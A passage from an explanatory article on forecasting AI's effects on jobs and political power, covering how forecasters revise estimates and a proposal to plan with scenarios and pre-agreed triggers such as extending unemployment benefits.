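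Scores also give people a reason to change their minds. Cotra publicly corrected a forecast within two months, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised its estimate of AI's importance within nine months. More corrections should come in 2030, when the next large group of tournament questions resolves. One of those questions is about labour force participation across rich countries, which is directly relevant to the forecasts for 2050.

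Correcting a forecast is useful only if there is still time to act on the correction. If forecasters learn in 2050 that people have permanently lost their political influence, it will be too late to prevent the loss. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict, for example by discouraging students from entering a profession or by leading a government to prevent mass unemployment.

Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest using forecasts much as military planners use scenarios, to prepare for serious possibilities without first agreeing on how likely they are. They recommend choosing in advance which observations should trigger a change of plan, and asking forecasters how different policies would alter the outcome. For example, a government could decide today to extend unemployment benefits if the employment gap in exposed jobs spreads to workers in their thirties, without knowing whether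 the chance of that is 5% or 50%.
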